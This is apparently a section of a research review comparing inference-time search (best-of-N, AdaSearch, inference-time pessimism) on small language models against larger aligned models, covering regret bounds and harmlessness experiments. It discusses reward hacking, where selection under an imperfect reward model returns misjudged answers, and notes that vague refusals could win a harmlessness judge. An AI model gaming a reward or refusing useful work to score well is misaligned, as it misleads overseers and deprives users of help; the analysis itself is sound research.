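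Modest differences in ability turn into large differences in coverage. Suppose a good answer needs ten correct steps. A small model that gets each step right half the time produces a good answer about once in 1,000 tries, and needs about 3,070 samples for a 95% chance of at least one. A larger model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of its tries and needs only 27 samples for the same chance. Search on the small model would use fewer FLOPs only if the larger model had over 100 times as many parameters. This comparison also assumes that the selector can recognise a good answer among the 3,070 samples.

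Search can do very little for a small model that lacks an ability, if "lacks" means that p is close to zero. But a model can behave badly without lacking an ability. If a small chat model refuses a dangerous request 5% of the time, 59 samples will include a refusal with 95% probability. By contrast, a model that hasn't learned that two medicines interact will produce the right warning only by luck, and the reward model must have learned about the interaction to pick the warning out. Search can therefore help with many alignment problems, because the base model already shows the desired behaviour occasionally, but it is poorly suited to making up for missing knowledge.

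Training depends on coverage as well. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage of high-quality responses is necessary and sufficient for post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining) and for best-of-N to succeed. RLHF needs coverage because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model generates. Its advantage over search is that what the model learns from a lucky sample on one prompt can carry over to other prompts. SFT can train the model on responses that the base model would practically never produce, because people or a larger model write the demonstrations.

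The same paper shows that cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can be a poor guide to how well the model performs after post-training or search. Coverage is a better guide, and next-token training improves it as a side effect. When choosing a small model for search, it is therefore better to measure how often good responses appear among its samples than to rely on its cross-entropy.

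### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

Reward models make mistakes, and an average over ordinary responses can hide the mistakes that matter. Huang and colleagues measure the error by ε², the mean squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over samples from the base model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is only 0.01. All of that error could come from responses that the base model gives once in 1,000 tries. The reward model would then be off by about 0.32 on each of them, since 0.32² / 1,000 is about 0.0001. A single sample would hardly ever be one of these responses, but best-of-3,000 would nearly always draw at least one, and may well return one if the reward model scores them too high.

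To turn this into a guarantee, Huang and colleagues compare the selection method with a comparator, a distribution of good responses that one would like to match. The regret is the comparator's average true reward minus the method's. A coefficient C measures coverage. It is the ratio of the comparator's probability for a response to the base model's, averaged over the comparator's responses. If the comparator draws only from the base model's good responses, and these make up a share p of the base model's responses, C is 1/p.

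Their first result is that any method that samples and scores responses has cases in which its regret is at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), however much compute it uses. In those cases, more samples cannot make up for a reward model that is wrong about rare responses. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.32, as in the example above.

For best-of-N they prove an upper bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

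regret ≲ C/N + ε × √N

and it holds once N is somewhat larger than C. The C/N part is the risk that the samples contain nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The ε√N part is the damage from reward hacking, and it grows with N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.54 for 20 samples, 0.19 for 160 and 0.51 for 2,560. These are not predictions, since the constants are missing, but the shape is right: there is a best N, and going far beyond it is as bad as stopping far short. In practice nobody knows C or ε for a given prompt, so nobody knows where the best N lies either.

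Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N falls short of the best possible guarantee. Its guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. If a developer cuts the reward model's error by a factor of 8, the best possible guarantee improves by a factor of 8, but the guarantee for best-of-N improves only by a factor of 4. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does this badly, so a better proof cannot remove the gap. They attribute it to a conflict over the size of N, which has to be large to find good responses but small to keep the search away from rare responses that the reward model misjudges.

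Best-of-N does match the optimal rate if the ratio of the comparator's probability to the base model's is bounded for every response, not just on average. This exception covers many practical cases. The largest ratio can be far above the average. For example, a comparator might behave like the base model, except that 0.1% of the time it gives a response that the base model gives once in a million tries. The average ratio is then about 2, but the largest is 1,000. When answers are simply right or wrong, and the comparator draws evenly from the right ones, the average and largest ratios are equal, so Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. For graded qualities such as helpfulness, Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be far greater than the average.

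Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, gives the two jobs to two separate settings. It works like this:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the responses, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

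A larger β makes the method more conservative. The weights rise linearly with the score, so a response with a very high score cannot dominate. The RLHF target instead multiplies each probability by an exponential of the score. In the ankle example with β = 1, the long answer with the made-up statistic gets 29% of the probability, compared with 34% under best-of-4 and 41% under the RLHF target. The short, correct advice gets 37% and becomes the most likely answer.

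Huang and colleagues prove that this method reaches the optimal rate if β is set well, and that for a fixed β its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. It needs somewhat more samples than best-of-N, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3). Choosing the ideal β also requires knowing C and ε, so β has to be tuned instead of N. Their experiments all used tasks with right and wrong answers, and the difference from best-of-N was often not statistically significant. They suspect this is because such tasks fall under the exception.

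They also note that the RLHF target can itself fail to reach the optimal guarantee, whatever the KL penalty, so switching from best-of-N to ordinary RLHF with the same reward model does not avoid the problem.

### Counting wins instead of reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favorably. They keep the same set-up of sampling and scoring but define success and error differently.

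| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error of scores | Share of response pairs it ranks wrongly |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Not optimal in general | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Remedy | Weights that rise linearly with score | Random choice among the top scorers |

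They justify the change by arguing that developers rely on comparisons both to train reward models and to evaluate open-ended answers, so nobody observes a true numerical reward. Squared error also depends on differences that don't affect best-of-N. For example, doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not which answers best-of-N picks.

Again leaving out logarithms, their bound on the loss in win rate is

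loss ≲ N × (share of pairs ranked wrongly) + (comparator's probability beyond N times the base model's)

The error is multiplied by N because Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as the base model does, so it can make the reward model's mistakes at most N times as common. The other part measures how much of the comparator N samples cannot reach. Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound for all sampling-and-scoring methods, so no selection rule can do much better in the worst case.

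The two analyses reach different results because they use different objectives. In the earlier analysis, best-of-N fails in cases where rare responses have a very high true reward. Missing those responses lowers average reward a lot but barely lowers the win rate. If best-of-N returns a response at the 97th percentile and the comparator returns one at the 99.9th, their win rates differ by 2.9 percentage points, however much better the second response is. The two papers are consistent. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ranking error gives no general guarantee about average reward, and the two analyses agree for right-or-wrong answers, where the two objectives are equivalent.

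Win rate seems a reasonable objective for tone or clarity, but it is harder to defend for safety, because a dangerous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. A system can have the best possible win rate and still make rare, severe mistakes that would lower its average true reward.

The guarantee is also weak in absolute terms. If a reward model ranks 10% of pairs wrongly, the error part of the bound reaches 100% at ten samples, so the bound no longer rules anything out. Best-of-N often does much better than that because real mistakes are not arranged in the worst possible way. The theorem explains why a well-tuned N is hard to beat, but it doesn't predict the win rate.

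Since reward hacking remains at large N, Sriraman and Block propose a small change. Their rule draws N samples and picks at random among the best N/M, for a fixed M, instead of returning the top response. With 300 samples and M = 30, it picks one of the top ten. No response becomes more than about 30 times as likely as under the base model, however large N is, so the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. The rule is easier to program than the pessimistic one, which they show can be arbitrarily worse by win rate. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice, since their rule needs tuning too.

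One extension of the result covers win rates measured against a different, stronger model, which evaluators often use. The error part of the bound is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio, over all responses, of the stronger model's probability to the base model's. When the opponent is a much larger model that regularly gives answers the small one almost never gives, L is enormous and the bound is too loose to be useful. The optimality result therefore supports best-of-N as a way to improve on the small model, but does not guarantee that the small model will match the large one.

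### Best-of-N against supervised fine-tuning

The results so far take the reward model as given. A developer with a limited number of training examples can use them either to train the language model or to train a reward model and leave the language model alone. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options in a setting simple enough for proofs. The work was prompted by an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on school mathematics, in which selection overtook SFT as the training set grew.

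Prompts and responses are binary strings, and every response has length T. A target function determines the correct response to each prompt. SFT uses n prompts with demonstrations and picks, from a given class of next-token predictors, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Best-of-N uses n prompts, each with one response from the base model labeled right or wrong. It picks a reward model from a matching class and uses it to choose among new samples. The label may depend on the whole response or only on its last token, as when a grader checks just the final answer. The base model must answer every prompt correctly with at least some fixed probability α, which is the coverage condition again.

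When the class contains the target and the demonstrations are perfect, SFT does better than best-of-N. Its error is at most proportional to log T / n, so lengthening responses from 10 tokens to 1,000 triples the bound. For best-of-N with last-token labels, the corresponding bound is proportional to T, so the same change makes it 100 times as large. Somerstep and colleagues show that the error itself can depend on T in this way. If n is below about T times half the complexity of the class, in some cases the error of best-of-N stays above a fixed level for every N. A last-token label reveals little about the steps, because a response can end in the right token after a series of wrong ones, whereas a demonstration shows each step. If the label covers the whole response, the bound for best-of-N is also logarithmic in T.

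The order can reverse when no predictor in the class matches the target exactly. SFT trains the model to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, but in use the model continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues construct a class of two predictors, one of which always ends in the right answer. However many demonstrations it gets, SFT picks the other, which always ends in the wrong answer. Best-of-N cannot fail this way if coverage is decent and some reward model in the class is accurate. If the base model is right half the time and the best reward model in the class mislabels 1% of responses, the bound guarantees about 92% correct answers with around six samples, ignoring constant factors. If the base model is right only 1% of the time, the same bound gives no guarantee.

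Noisy demonstrations can also favour best-of-N. Here the target is in the class, but the demonstrations vary in how they reach the right answer. Both methods eventually succeed. For a finite class of predictors, the number of examples best-of-N needs does not depend on T. In some cases, however, SFT needs a number proportional to T, and with fewer it has a substantial chance of being right only half the time. How fast SFT learns from noisy demonstrations in general is still unknown, because there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

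From this, Somerstep and colleagues conclude that SFT suits settings where the model can represent the task exactly and best-of-N suits settings where it cannot. They expect SFT to do better relative to best-of-N as models become more expressive, particularly on long responses. A small model is less likely to be able to represent the target, which favours search, but it is also less likely to produce a good response at all, which search requires.

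The main results concern a setting much simpler than a chatbot, with a two-letter alphabet, responses of fixed length, predictors that always give the same output, and rewards of 0 or 1. In this setting, SFT picks a predictor from scratch and gets no benefit from pretraining. The comparison counts training examples and ignores both the compute per answer and the extra labour of writing a full demonstration rather than marking an answer right or wrong. Several results, including the total failure of SFT, prove only that a bad case exists. The reward model has to come from a class matched to the language model, whereas a developer can pair a small language model with a much larger reward model. The comparison also excludes combinations of the methods, such as using SFT to raise coverage before searching.

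### Right and wrong answers in the tail

The regret bounds show that best-of-N can get worse, but not on which prompts it will. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) addresses this by analyzing the scores of right and wrong answers separately. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Each extra sample can raise at most one of these two top scores, so it can change the selected answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

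Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The largest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). For small n the mean dominates this expression, and for large n the spread does. That gives four patterns as the number of samples grows:

| | Right answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
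|---|---|---|
| Right answers score higher on average | Accuracy keeps improving | Accuracy improves, then falls |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then improves | Accuracy keeps falling |

Reward hacking is the top right case. The reward model prefers right answers on the whole, but its scores for wrong answers vary more, and eventually some wrong answer gets a higher score than any right one. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for n gives the turnover point:

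n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, n* is about 259 when the means differ by 1, but only about 4 when they differ by 0.5. Because n* grows exponentially with the square of the difference between the means, a small loss of accuracy in the reward model can reduce the number of samples the method tolerates from hundreds to a handful.

Yano and colleagues point out that n* is roughly the number of samples at which the top-scoring wrong answers catch up with the top-scoring right ones, not the exact best number of samples. It agreed well with the observed peak in their simulations, but it can also be far off. In the case with n* = 259, if half of all answers are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, a direct calculation puts the peak near 16 samples, with about 71% accuracy. By 259 samples, accuracy falls to about 64%. The formula also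 ignores how many answers are right. When right answers are rare, fewer of them are sampled, and the wrong ones can overtake them at a much smaller number of samples.

Even when an imperfect reward model would pick a right answer given enough samples, its failure rate falls more slowly than a perfect selector's. With a perfect selector and a base model that is right 10% of the time, the failure rate falls exponentially, from 4.2% at 30 samples to 0.2% at 60. If the reward model's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of n, the number of samples, and the power depends on the ratio of the two curves' spreads. When the scores of right answers have 1.2 times the spread of those of wrong ones, the power is 0.44, and doubling the number of samples removes only about a quarter of the failures, leaving aside some factors that change more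 slowly. Calculations of what small models could achieve with unlimited sampling usually assume a perfect selector.

To see whether real scores look like this, Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to existing responses from language models to mathematics and programming problems. The data covered 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each. Right answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, and wrong answers often had the wider spread, a combination that leads to reward hacking. They also used the theory to build a stopping rule that needs no answer key. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores for a prompt, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling when n passes the estimated n*. With a reward model that was particularly prone to hacking, the rule raised accuracy and used fewer samples on the problems where hacking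 occurred, but it did not help on the others.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026), which bounds the regret of any method that reweights the base model's samples, also makes the choice of method depend on the tail of the score distribution. According to Yano and colleagues, it finds that picking the top-scoring answer works when very high scores are rare, and that a pessimistic rule is better when they are common. Their own analysis adds that the overall distribution of scores is not enough to choose between the two, because a long tail of high scores does no harm if most of the answers in it are right.

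All of this concerns problems with right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work, and their stopping rule works only where the scores separate into two groups. One could try the same analysis on harmful and harmless replies, which divide into two classes more clearly than helpful and unhelpful ones do. A chat reply can be kind and clear but wrong about one fact. In such cases, the only way to learn what kinds of responses the reward model scores highest is to have people read them.

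## Experiments on preference and safety with small and larger models

No theorem guarantees that a small model with search will match a large one, so the claim depends on experiments. In the most direct experiment, Quamar and colleagues tested AdaSearch, a blockwise search with a front-loaded schedule. With it, eight models of about 7 billion parameters all beat Llama-405B on a test of harmlessness.

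### AdaSearch against a 405B model

Six of the eight models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The other two were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained further with SFT and one with DPO. The test used 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that mixes everyday requests with attempts to get help with something harmful. The 0.3B reward model scored the candidates. Answers were limited to 128 tokens, and AdaSearch and best-of-30 had the same token budget.

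GPT-4.1 compared each small model's answer with Llama-405B's. It received the two answers in random order, had to pick one, and had instructions to consider only which was more harmless. Quamar and colleagues repeated the judging three times and averaged the results. The small models' win rates were:

| Small model | No search | Best-of-30 | AdaSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39.0% | 50.7% | 70.6% |
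| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 42.7% | 71.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.8% | 42.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.2% | 46.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.3% | 60.5% | 73.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 41.3% | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | 64.6% | 57.1% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-DPO | 70.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% |

All eight models exceed 70% with AdaSearch, while best-of-30 helps four of them and hurts the other four. These results are the basis for Quamar and colleagues' claim about matching models over 50 times larger.

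How much we can learn about size from this result depends on which Llama-405B they used. Meta released both a base model, with pretraining only, and a chat model with alignment training, and Quamar and colleagues don't specify the version. The base model seems more likely given the first column of the table, where, without any search, Pythia wins 41% of comparisons and the 8B model with DPO wins 71%. Those results would be odd against a chat model that reliably refuses dangerous requests. If it was the base model, the result is like the 1.3B RLHF model's win over plain GPT-3, and it is weak evidence about a large model that has also had alignment training.

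The judge's instructions may also explain the high plain scores. When someone asks for a recipe, both answers are usually harmless, and a judge that has to pick one will push the win rate towards 50%. Under the same instructions, a vague refusal can beat a useful answer, so a model could score well by helping less. The reward model also had an advantage on this test because its training data included human preferences from HH-RLHF itself.

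Quamar and colleagues equalised the budget between the two search methods but not between model sizes. That doesn't favour the small models, since a 7B model with 30 samples and this reward model uses about half as much compute as one answer from the 405B model. However, the comparison is unfair to the larger model because only the small models used search. If search improved Llama-405B as much as it improved Mistral, Mistral's win rate would return to about 44%.

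Sampling error is too small to explain the main result. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, and one near 74% has a margin of about 5. Repeating the judging averages out some of the judge's inconsistency but adds no prompts. Mistral's fall from 43.8% to 42.0% with best-of-30 is well within the margin, so it is not evidence of harm, but its rise to 73.8% is far too large to be chance. Smaller gaps need more care, because sampling error remains even with more prompts. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a fine-tuning study that evaluates small and larger models with the same procedure, has a standard error of up to 1.9 points with 805 prompts. It also notes that comparing two models on shared prompts calls for a paired analysis of their differences on each prompt.

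### Why best-of-N fell short

Quamar and colleagues also compared each model's searched answers with its own plain ones, using the same dataset and judge. Best-of-30 did nearly as well as AdaSearch in this comparison. For Mistral, best-of-30 won 76.7% of the time and AdaSearch won 80.1%. It is hard to see how best-of-30 could beat Mistral's plain answers that often, yet do no better than they did against Llama-405B.

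The Bradley-Terry formula shows how large the discrepancy is. Under that formula, odds multiply. Mistral with best-of-30 beats plain Mistral at odds of 3.29 to 1, and plain Mistral beats Llama-405B at odds of 0.78 to 1. Mistral with best-of-30 should then beat Llama-405B at odds of 2.56 to 1, or 72% of the time. The reported figure is 42%. The same calculation for all eight models gives:

| Small model | Best-of-30, predicted | Best-of-30, reported | AdaSearch, predicted | AdaSearch, reported |
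|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66% | 51% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 43% | 72% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 42% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65% | 46% | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 77% | 61% | 78% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 63% | 62% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | 80% | 57% | 86% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-DPO | 80% | 67% | 87% | 85% |

The AdaSearch predictions are all within 5 points of the reported figures. For best-of-30, seven of the eight reported figures are 13 to 30 points below the predictions. A judge's preferences don't have to follow the formula, but it would be strange for them to follow it for one search method and not the other. A simpler explanation is that something besides the search differed in the best-of-30 runs against Llama-405B, such as the prompt format or the sampling settings. If so, best-of-30 would probably beat Llama-405B on this test too, and AdaSearch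 would be only somewhat better than best-of-30.

Another set of measurements hints at an uncontrolled difference. Quamar and colleagues measured the perplexity of DeepSeek-7B's answers on HarmfulQA, a second set of harmful questions. Perplexity is lower when a separate language model gives the text a higher probability, so fluent text usually has low perplexity. It was 38 for plain answers and 35 for best-of-30, but about 11 for blockwise search with any schedule. Selection by reward can't explain that drop, because best-of-30 had a slightly higher average reward (0.21) than the even schedule (0.20). This evidence isn't conclusive either, since a few garbled answers could inflate an average perplexity.

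There are reasons to expect blockwise search to do modestly better than best-of-30. AdaSearch's steepest schedule tries 64 openings, while best-of-30 tries 30. If 5% of a model's openings lead to a refusal, 64 openings will include at least one 96% of the time, and 30 openings 79% of the time. But best-of-30 uses the reward model to score finished answers, whereas AdaSearch makes its most consequential choice after the first block, when the scores are least reliable. The correlation between the reward model's score for a partial answer and its score for the complete answer was only 0.51 after one block, and rose to 0.97 by the third.

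The table shows results against each model's own plain answers, averaged over the eight models. These results separate the effect of searching in blocks from the effect of the schedule. Back-loaded schedules, such as [8,16,32,64], put most samples in the last block.

| Test | Best-of-30 | Blocks, back-loaded | Blocks, even | Blocks, front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
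| HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews, positive tone | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| School mathematics | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Even blocks add 4 to 8 points over best-of-30, and front-loading adds another 1 to 2. Most of the gain comes from searching in blocks, although the poor results of back-loading suggest that early blocks matter more than late ones.

### AdaSearch on other tasks

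Adding branches helped further. When Quamar and colleagues applied a front-loaded schedule to beam search, the win rate against plain answers on HH-RLHF rose from 78.0% to 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.8% to 86.4% for the SFT version. They matched compute between beam-search schedules, but beam search may not have used the same compute as AdaSearch.

Another experiment compared AdaSearch with fine-tuning on the film review task, using four models trained by SFT for one pass through a set of positive reviews. The SFT models won between 52% and 63% of comparisons, while AdaSearch on the same models without SFT won between 84% and 93%. The test favors AdaSearch because the reward model scores how positive a review is and the judge picks the more positive one, whereas SFT only teaches the model to write like people who enjoyed a film. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Mistral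 with AdaSearch scores 93% in this comparison but 84% in the main results for the same task.

On HH-RLHF the difference was much smaller. AdaSearch beat DPO by 78.7% to 72.3% on an 8B Llama model that had already undergone SFT, and by 81.3% to 80.0% on a Mistral model. The second gap is well within the error. The DPO runs used LoRA and covered only a quarter of the training set, so a fuller run might have closed the first gap.

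School mathematics gave the most uneven results. The figures are again win rates against the model's own answers without search, as judged by GPT-4.1, not the share of correct answers. AdaSearch raised Mistral from 53.7% with best-of-30 to 77.2%, but Pythia fell from 21.7% to 19.1%. That fall is about eight prompts out of 300 and could easily be chance. More importantly, with either method, Pythia's answers without search were judged better about four times out of five. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-7B also had win rates below 50% with AdaSearch.

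Quamar and colleagues suspect that existing reward models are poor at scoring long chains of reasoning. Their procedure also leaves the 7B mathematics reward model with less to score for some base models, because it gives scores at markers inserted after each numbered step, and those models don't number their steps. The judge isn't fully reliable here either. It was instructed to strongly prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and in one published example its verdict incorrectly states that the winning answer doesn't calculate the final profit, which is in the answer's last line.

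### Safety under attack

A few experiments compare small models with a large model that has clearly had alignment training. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8B Llama chat model on harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark, disguised by two methods for getting round a model's safety training. On a scale up to 1, where higher is safer, the model scored 0.88 after special training and 0.94 when search was added. The paper reports the 0.94 as comparable to the score of Claude-3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

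Most of the improvement came from training. Zhang and colleagues first taught the model to reason step by step about the risks of a request. They then had it search over its own reasoning, rate the results, and train on the better steps by DPO, for three rounds. The best of the other training methods they tried reached only 0.73. They used the same search trees to train the process reward model that guided the final best-of-N or beam search. This search halved the remaining shortfall, from 0.12 to 0.06. That is a useful gain, but the model had already learned to recognise the attacks it would face, since its training data included jailbreak prompts. The result therefore can't show that search would bring an ordinary 8B model to the same level.

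*Saffron-1* (2025) measures the compute that this kind of protection needs. It applies best-of-N, beam search and tree search to an 8B Llama chat model, with a 1B safety classifier as the reward model. By FLOP count, a classifier this small should add only about an eighth to the compute used for generation, but the measured overhead made all these methods much less efficient. The paper compares search methods on one small model and does not test whether a larger model would be a better use of the same compute.

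### Feedback and editing

Search can also revise answers instead of only choosing among them. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built a system in which one model writes an answer, a second comments on it, and a third edits the answer based on up to three of the comments. To train the second and third models, they collected comments and edits from over 7,000 people. All three models have 70 billion parameters in the main experiments.

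They tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, more than half of them about programming. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older version, and the score is the win rate.

| System | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.3 |
| Nemotron-70B, no search | 85.0 |
| Nemotron-70B, one round of feedback and editing | 87.0 |
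| Nemotron-70B, best-of-16 | 88.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 90.4 |
| Nemotron-70B, 8 answers with extra feedback | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.3 |
| The same 8 answers, newer selector | 92.7 |

Nemotron-70B is NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama. It was already 16 points ahead of the 405B chat model before any search, so its training explains most of that lead. Wang and colleagues switched reward models after their first experiments, when they noticed that the original did not always pick the best answer. The score in the last row depends on this switch. With the original reward model, the system scored 91.0, below DeepSeek R1 and too close to o1-preview to separate the two.

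A fairer comparison of sizes uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which initially scored 62.4, below the 405B chat model's 69.3. One round of feedback and editing raised its score to 74.8. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, it still scored slightly lower than the 405B model, at 36.9 compared with 39.3. Llama 3.3 is also a newer generation than the 405B model, and the helper models had training that the 405B model did not.

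The 70B system still needs a lot of compute. Its best version generates about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer. At 140 GFLOPs per token, that takes nearly three times the compute of one answer from a 405B model, not counting the 70B model that selects the winner. Most of the work can run in parallel, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the user waits about twice as long.

In a human check of this result, annotators preferred the full system's answer on 16 of 44 usable prompts and the plain model's on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. If there were no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so the check agrees with the automatic score but is not conclusive.

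In an extra experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 18.3 on Arena Hard by itself. Its score fell to 15.8 when 8B models wrote comments on its answers and edited them. With 70B models doing this instead, it rose to 34.0, about half the score of the 405B chat model, but the system as a whole was no longer small. These runs used a single round, so more samples might have helped. Fine-tuning the 8B model on about 22,000 answers from the full 70B system raised its score to 55.5 with no search at inference time, though its answers became more than twice as long.

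A mid-sized model can sometimes revise its own answers. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers, had a reward model pick the best and worst, and prompted the language model to explain the difference and write new answers accordingly. Mistral's 22B chat model reached 72.2 on Arena Hard this way, close to the 69.3 that Wang and colleagues list for the 405B chat model, although comparing scores across papers is risky. Li and colleagues also tested weaker models and found that the method depends on the model's ability to understand and act on such critiques, which is consistent with the failure of the 8B helpers.

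### When the samples are all alike

Search can only help if the samples differ in quality. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, examined this variation in three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They generated up to 64 answers to each of 250 prompts, of which 120 were open-ended requests such as brainstorming or creative writing, 80 were mostly factual questions with prose answers, and 50 were mathematics problems.

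The method selects an answer without a reward model. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar answers, and returns the most central answer in the largest group. For mathematics, it returns the most common final result. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the selected prose answers from 1 to 10.

Voting raised accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 29 percentage points. On the open-ended requests it added at most 0.30 points out of 10, even at the best number of samples for each model, and on the factual questions it gave the main model no measurable gain. The samples were too similar for voting to help. For a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of the 3B Qwen chat model's answers fell into one group. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", the model opened all 64 answers the same way and varied only the factors it listed.

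Alignment training seems to be why the chat model's answers are so uniform. In the 3B Qwen base model, the largest group held only 38% of the answers. A 7B chat model from the same family was as uniform as the 3B chat model, though it was tested on only 20 prompts. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, restored some variety. But it lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17, so voting at the higher temperature was worse than a single answer at the normal setting.

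The study doesn't rule out gains from best-of-N. Voting returns the most typical answer, whereas a reward model can pick an unusually good one. Two answers with nearly the same meaning can also differ in accuracy or tone, and Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their measure treats answers with the same framing but different substance as alike. Voting could even reduce safety, because it discards the rare refusals that best-of-N with a decent reward model would find.

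Still, the loss of variety fits the AdaSearch results. On HH-RLHF, best-of-30 answers from Llama-3.1-8B with SFT beat the same model's plain answers in 69.3% of comparisons, while the DPO version's did so in 61.7%. The gap was wider on film reviews, at 89.2% and 72.6%. The small models that developers would deploy have usually had such training, so they may gain less from search than the base models in most of these experiments.

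### Giving the larger model search too

*Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025) applies the same repeated sampling to small and large models. It compares Llama models of 8B and 70B, Qwen models of 14B and 72B, and Aya models of 8B and 32B, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. This design can show whether the larger model gains as well, which the AdaSearch comparison can't. However, the two Llama models differ in generation as well as size, with the 70B model being the newer one. The design also doesn't equalise compute, because generating the same number of samples takes far more FLOPs with a 70B model than with an 8B one.

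A study of tool use suggests that search can narrow the gap between small and large models. *ToolRM* (2025) applied best-of-32 to models from 0.6B to 70B that had to call software functions correctly. Models of every size improved, and the smallest improved most. With a 14B reward model, the 0.6B model went from 39.5% to 64.4%, and an 8B model reached 70.5%, 5.6 points above the best result without search. But these tasks have right and wrong answers, and the reward model was over 20 times the size of the smallest generator. Thirty-two samples from the 0.6B model, each scored by the 14B reward model, take about 930 GFLOPs per token position, compared with 140 for a single answer from a 70B model.

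Another option is to use the large model only for requests the small one handles poorly. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) has a 2.4B model write several answers and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. If that perplexity is still too high, the program passes the request on, eventually to GPT-4o-mini. On a set of open-ended requests judged by GPT-4o, the combination and the large model alone won about equally often, and the combination cost less in large-model fees. Those fees exclude the small model's computing, and the result depends on having access to the large model.

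The WebGPT calculation by Nakano and colleagues is still the closest work to an equal-compute comparison on open-ended answers. They found that, as the compute budget grew, it was efficient to increase both model size and the number of samples. None of the newer experiments repeats this calculation for alignment with current models.

These tests are limited evidence for choosing between a small model with search and a well-aligned large model of 2026, because the strongest opponents, Claude-3.5, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, date from 2024 and early 2025. Arena Hard measures wins against a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a score of 92.7 leaves little room to measure further improvement. The harmlessness test is also narrow, since answers of 128 tokens can't show how a model behaves over a long conversation or when it has to give detailed advice on a sensitive subject.

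The AdaSearch results are good evidence that search makes a small model's short answers more harmless. To show that search can replace a large aligned model, an experiment would have to use a named chat model, judge helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and apply search to both models with the same reward model. The larger model could search with the same amount of compute, since the 440 GFLOPs per token position that AdaSearch needs with a 7B model would also be enough for three samples from a 70B model, or five from a 405B mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token.

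## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

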